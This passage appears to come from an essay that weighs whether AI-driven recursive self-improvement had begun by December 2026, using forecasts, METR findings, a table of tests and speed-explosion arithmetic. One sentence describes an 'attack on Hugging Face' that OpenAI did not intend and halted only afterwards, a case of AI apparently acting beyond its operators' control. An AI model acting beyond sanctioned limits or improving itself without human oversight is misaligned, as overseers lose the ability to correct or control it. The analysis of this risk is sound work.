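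These errors are large for specialists, but they concern timing. Lifland and colleagues infer an acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that some of them had published the year before. A forecast that is off by five months still describes a world people can foresee to some extent. The same scenario erred in the other direction on real work inside companies, where Naam finds that it overstated the length of tasks AI could do by more than a hundredfold.

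Lifland and colleagues now think that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably improve enough during 2027 that a company would prefer an all-machine research team to the best human researchers. Their title also places the intelligence explosion in 2027. So even forecasters who expect it very soon don't say that it has happened.

People also still have a good deal of control. METR learned that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. Kaplan writes that Anthropic must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which suggests that the company has not already lost that oversight. The attack on Hugging Face shows how people could lose control, since OpenAI did not intend it and stopped it only after it had happened.

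### The tests in December 2026

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of capability with outside inputs held fixed | Lacks data | Anthropic's pace has about doubled, but its computing power was growing too |
| Generation time | Not met | Cycles have shortened, but large training runs still take months |
| Total elasticity of the feedback above 1 | Lacks data | Nobody outside the companies can measure the main factor |
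| Gains carry over from AI research to most kinds of work | Not met | The clearest gains are in tasks that computers can check |
| Productivity growth rises year after year | Not met | Furman finds no large gains |
| Capital's share of income climbs towards 100% | Lacks data | One or two years of accounts can't establish a climb |

gw infers a generation time of five or six months between the model of March 2026 and the base of the next big improvement, after about two years of stalled pretraining. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. Unless companies can build a much better model without such a run, they can complete only three or four of these cycles a year. That is enough for very fast progress, but nowhere near a mathematical singularity, which requires the length of the cycles to shrink toward zero.

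Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research effort rose by about 9% per index point, when at least 15% was needed. This elasticity could already be higher, and Lifland and colleagues argue that it must have risen recently. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop a further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding.

New results could settle the question of acceleration fairly soon. Cotra points out that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The arithmetic resembles Solomonoff's speed explosion. Suppose the speed doubles each time Anthropic makes as much progress as used to take two years. It last made that much in the twelve months to October 2026. The same amount would next take six months, then three, and so on, and the infinite series would end by October 2027. If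 Anthropic sped up only once, the six months to April 2027 will bring one year's worth of progress at the old pace instead of two. A difference that large should be visible in the company's scores, if it allows them to be published.
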